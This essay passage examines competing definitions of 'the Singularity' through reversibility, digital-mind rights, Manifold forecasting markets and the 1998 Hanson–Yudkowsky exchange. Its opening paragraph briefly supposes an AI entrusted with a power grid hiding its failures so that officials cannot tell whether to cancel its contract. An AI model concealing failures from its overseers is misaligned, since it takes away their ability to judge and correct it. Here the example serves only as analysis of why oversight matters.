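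The horizon definition gives people a reason to prefer choices they can reverse. Suppose a government is considering handing its power grid to a superhuman AI for ten years. It has no idea whether the AI will save or waste a billion dollars a year, so it treats the two as equally likely. A binding ten-year contract has an expected gain of zero. If the government can cancel after one year, it gains ten billion in the good case and loses only one billion in the bad case, for an expected gain of 4.5 billion. But the right to cancel is valuable only if officials can recognize a bad result and still have the power to end the contract, so the trial would be almost useless if the AI hid its failures for a year.

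In October 2026, Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* described the approach of superhuman AI as a possible "point of no return" and argued that the world beyond it depends on choices people make now. A black hole's event horizon is both a point of no return and a limit on what outsiders can see, but the horizon definition includes only the limit. Either can occur without the other. Burning the only copy of a manuscript is irreversible, although anyone can predict the result. If a radio station lets an unfamiliar AI choose its music for a week, nobody knows what it will play, but the station can easily go back. Someone who worries about permanent mistakes should therefore check whether a choice can be reversed, even when its effects are easy to foresee.

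If the Singularity means the creation of digital minds, the main questions are how to find out whether a program can suffer, what legal standing it should have, and who may copy it. In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for any of this. Their respondents expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could gain or lose, and thought moderate support for basic protection from harm might emerge within ten years of the first digital mind, but that support for full civil rights would remain limited. If the law followed public opinion, it might forbid an owner to torture a conscious program but allow the owner to make and sell a million copies of it.

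The survey also asked about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040. Opinions were mixed but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents worried that digital minds might then arrive later, when more was at stake. In principle, such a moratorium would allow research on AI that feels nothing, but without a test for experience nobody could tell which projects it covered. A politician who promised to "prevent the Singularity" could mean this moratorium or a pause on self-improving AI, but the pause would not stop anyone from running conscious uploads.

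People may have to make these decisions without agreeing on which systems are conscious. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argue that continuing public deliberation could still produce a shared view of how to treat AI. This seems possible for rules that require little sacrifice, such as a ban on cruelty. Agreement on voting rights would be harder to reach, because people who think the new voters are programs with no consciousness would have to share power with them.

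The separate definitions raise related concerns. In the survey, 89% of respondents thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. If they are right, people who care mainly about digital minds have a reason to follow AI research closely, because it may determine when those minds arrive and who controls them.

### Settling a bet

Chalmers points out that some disputes about words matter a great deal, as when a judge has to decide what a law or contract covers. The definition also matters in a bet on the Singularity, because somebody eventually has to decide who won.

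*How many years until the singularity?* (2022), a question on Manifold, a site where people trade play money on forecasts, ends when a self-improving AI "outpowers the combined might of human civilization". One trader asked about "a superhuman pet", an AI far more capable than people but still under its operators' control. The answer was that only a runaway singularity would count. Such an AI would still be the Singularity under the superhuman-mind definition, so two traders could agree about everything it would do and still bet against each other. The average forecast was 23 years, or late 2045.

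Traders gave a 66% chance to Manifold's *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?*, which has much more detailed rules. Software advances must make AI at least 100 times more effective for the same hardware cost within some five-year period. By the later part of that period, AI must also be doing most of the intellectual work of frontier AI research, roughly 50–80% at minimum. Making researchers two to five times as productive would not be enough by itself, so the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic would not settle the question.

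The first condition is easier to meet than it looks. A hundredfold gain in five years is about 2.5-fold a year, and one argument in Caviola and Saad's survey rested on the assumption that software efficiency was already tripling every year, which would give a 243-fold gain over five years. Steady progress could therefore meet the condition without an explosion. Feedback loops appear in the rules mainly in the examples of what doesn't count, so a trader who uses the strict explosion definition might be unhappy with the result.

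Manifold's *Will a conscious computer be built before 2050?*, which relates to the digital-minds definition, depends on a formal declaration that computers should be considered conscious. At least ten signatories must have a relevant PhD, a research post and peer-reviewed publications. This is a sensible way to settle a bet, but it measures experts' opinions rather than whether a computer is conscious. The answer would be no if a computer had been conscious since 2030 but too few experts signed, and yes if ten signed and a thousand objected.

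Traders gave this a 60% chance. In Manifold's market *Before what year will a conscious computer be built?*, which uses nearly the same test, the chances for the periods up to 2050 add up to only 46%. Both markets had few traders, so neither figure is strong evidence.

A question based on the superhuman-mind definition could use a list of tasks fixed in advance, as Marcus's bet did. Under the acceleration definition, the question could be whether world output will double within some two-year period before 2040. Economic statistics could settle that fairly well, although someone would have to defend the choice of two years.

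The horizon definition is the hardest to turn into a bet. One could score forecasters by the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the best forecasters did no better than that on questions about the coming year, and smarter minds were driving events, we would have reached the horizon. But the verdict would depend largely on which questions were chosen, since some events, such as the sunrise, would be easy to predict even after the Singularity.

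Bets on indirect signs can be worse. Another Manifold market, which tracks "progress toward AI singularity", includes an agreement between the United States and China to restrict frontier AI research. Such an agreement might mean that governments thought the Singularity was near, but it could also prevent the Singularity.

### Disagreements about history

Ben and Clara might agree on a definition, accept METR's report, and still expect very different things by 2040. Fisher and Severini think this is common, because many disputes about AI are really disagreements about history. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists", and those who doubt it "skeptics". The two sides differ over three questions:

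- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognize it if it did?
- How far back, and how far ahead, should forecasters look?
- Will new ideas arrive faster than the obstacles to further progress, at about the same rate, or more slowly?

The second question could explain why Ben and Clara disagree. If Ben looks back over thousands of years, he sees that farming and industry each made the economy grow much faster, so a third jump seems plausible to him. Clara looks at the last century in the United States, where growth in income per person averaged about 2% a year despite the arrival of computers and the internet, and she expects AI to fit the same pattern. Some economists distrust long forecasts. Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

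Fisher and Severini say that nobody can answer their three questions by scientific proof. This is reasonable for the first question, at least if intelligence includes real understanding, but too strong for the third. In one of their own examples, Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, but it later passed 90% in the United States. People could see that the forecast was wrong without settling the philosophy of history. Ben and Clara may be unable to prove whose view of the past is better, but they can write down what they expect by 2030 and compare it with what happens.

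Their third question is also too broad to separate the definitions. Their "Singularity" world is a future in which ideas outpace obstacles, and it includes both Good's explosion and Kurzweil's accelerating returns. Someone who expected that future would still have to say whether it required self-improving machines.

### Whether to keep the word

The dispute over whether to keep the word also goes back to 1998. When Hanson opened the debate on Vinge's ideas in *Singularity discussion has begun*, he urged people to make clear what claims they were debating before they got too far. By 11 September he was frustrated, writing that many people saw big, fast change coming but few seemed to agree on what it was or why they expected it. He complained that discussions broke up into lists of possibilities, and no single view got enough criticism for anyone to make progress. He had tried to keep everyone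 to Vinge's concept, but many preferred to talk about their own.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see the problem. He thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test, so somebody had to supply a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. Hanson answered that people were now spending more time on Yudkowsky's concept than on Vinge's, and that he had asked about Vinge's to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people".

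Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was treating the Singularity as an idea in Vinge's head. He thought Vinge had noticed the Singularity rather than invented it. "For me, the Singularity is a real event that happens to a civilization," Yudkowsky wrote, and he was asking about Earth's civilization. If the Singularity came through improvements to human brains, his own description of a self-improving AI would be irrelevant, however reasonable it had seemed.

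Yudkowsky was right that the future matters more than what Vinge had in mind. People can also use a word for something real while being wrong about its nature, as sailors did when they called whales fish. But sailors could point at a whale, while people in 1998 could identify Earth's Singularity only by describing it, and their descriptions might fit different events.

His first reply contains a better solution. He listed six subjects that the debate depended on, including the progress of computing, how a self-improving AI would develop, and how society might disrupt the technology. People can argue about all six without using the word "Singularity", as Chalmers later recommended. Keeping everyone to Vinge's concept did not work, as Hanson admitted when he gave up the discussion.

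The best reason to keep the word is that people may need a name for the whole transition. "Industrial Revolution" covers steam engines, factories and the growth of cities, and historians find the term useful without agreeing which of these was essential. "Intelligence explosion" covers only part of what might happen, which is why Ladish wanted a word for the outcome. If all the changes came within a few months, a single name would be convenient and the differences between the definitions would rarely matter.

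People who prefer separate terms can cite the confusion over dates and policies, and the utopian associations that led Bostrom to avoid the word. A word's associations can affect what people do. Chalmers notes that whether a community calls an act "torture" may greatly change attitudes towards it, even if everyone agrees on what happened. Fisher and Severini warn that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company that declares the Singularity has begun may encourage that belief without making a definite claim.

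Separate terms are clearly better for forecasts and laws, because somebody has to decide whether the event has happened. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is also weaker than it looks, because that name became popular only in the 1880s, when people could look back and see that the changes had happened together. Nobody yet knows whether self-improving AI, superhuman minds and digital minds will arrive together, and using one name for all three makes it easy to assume they will.
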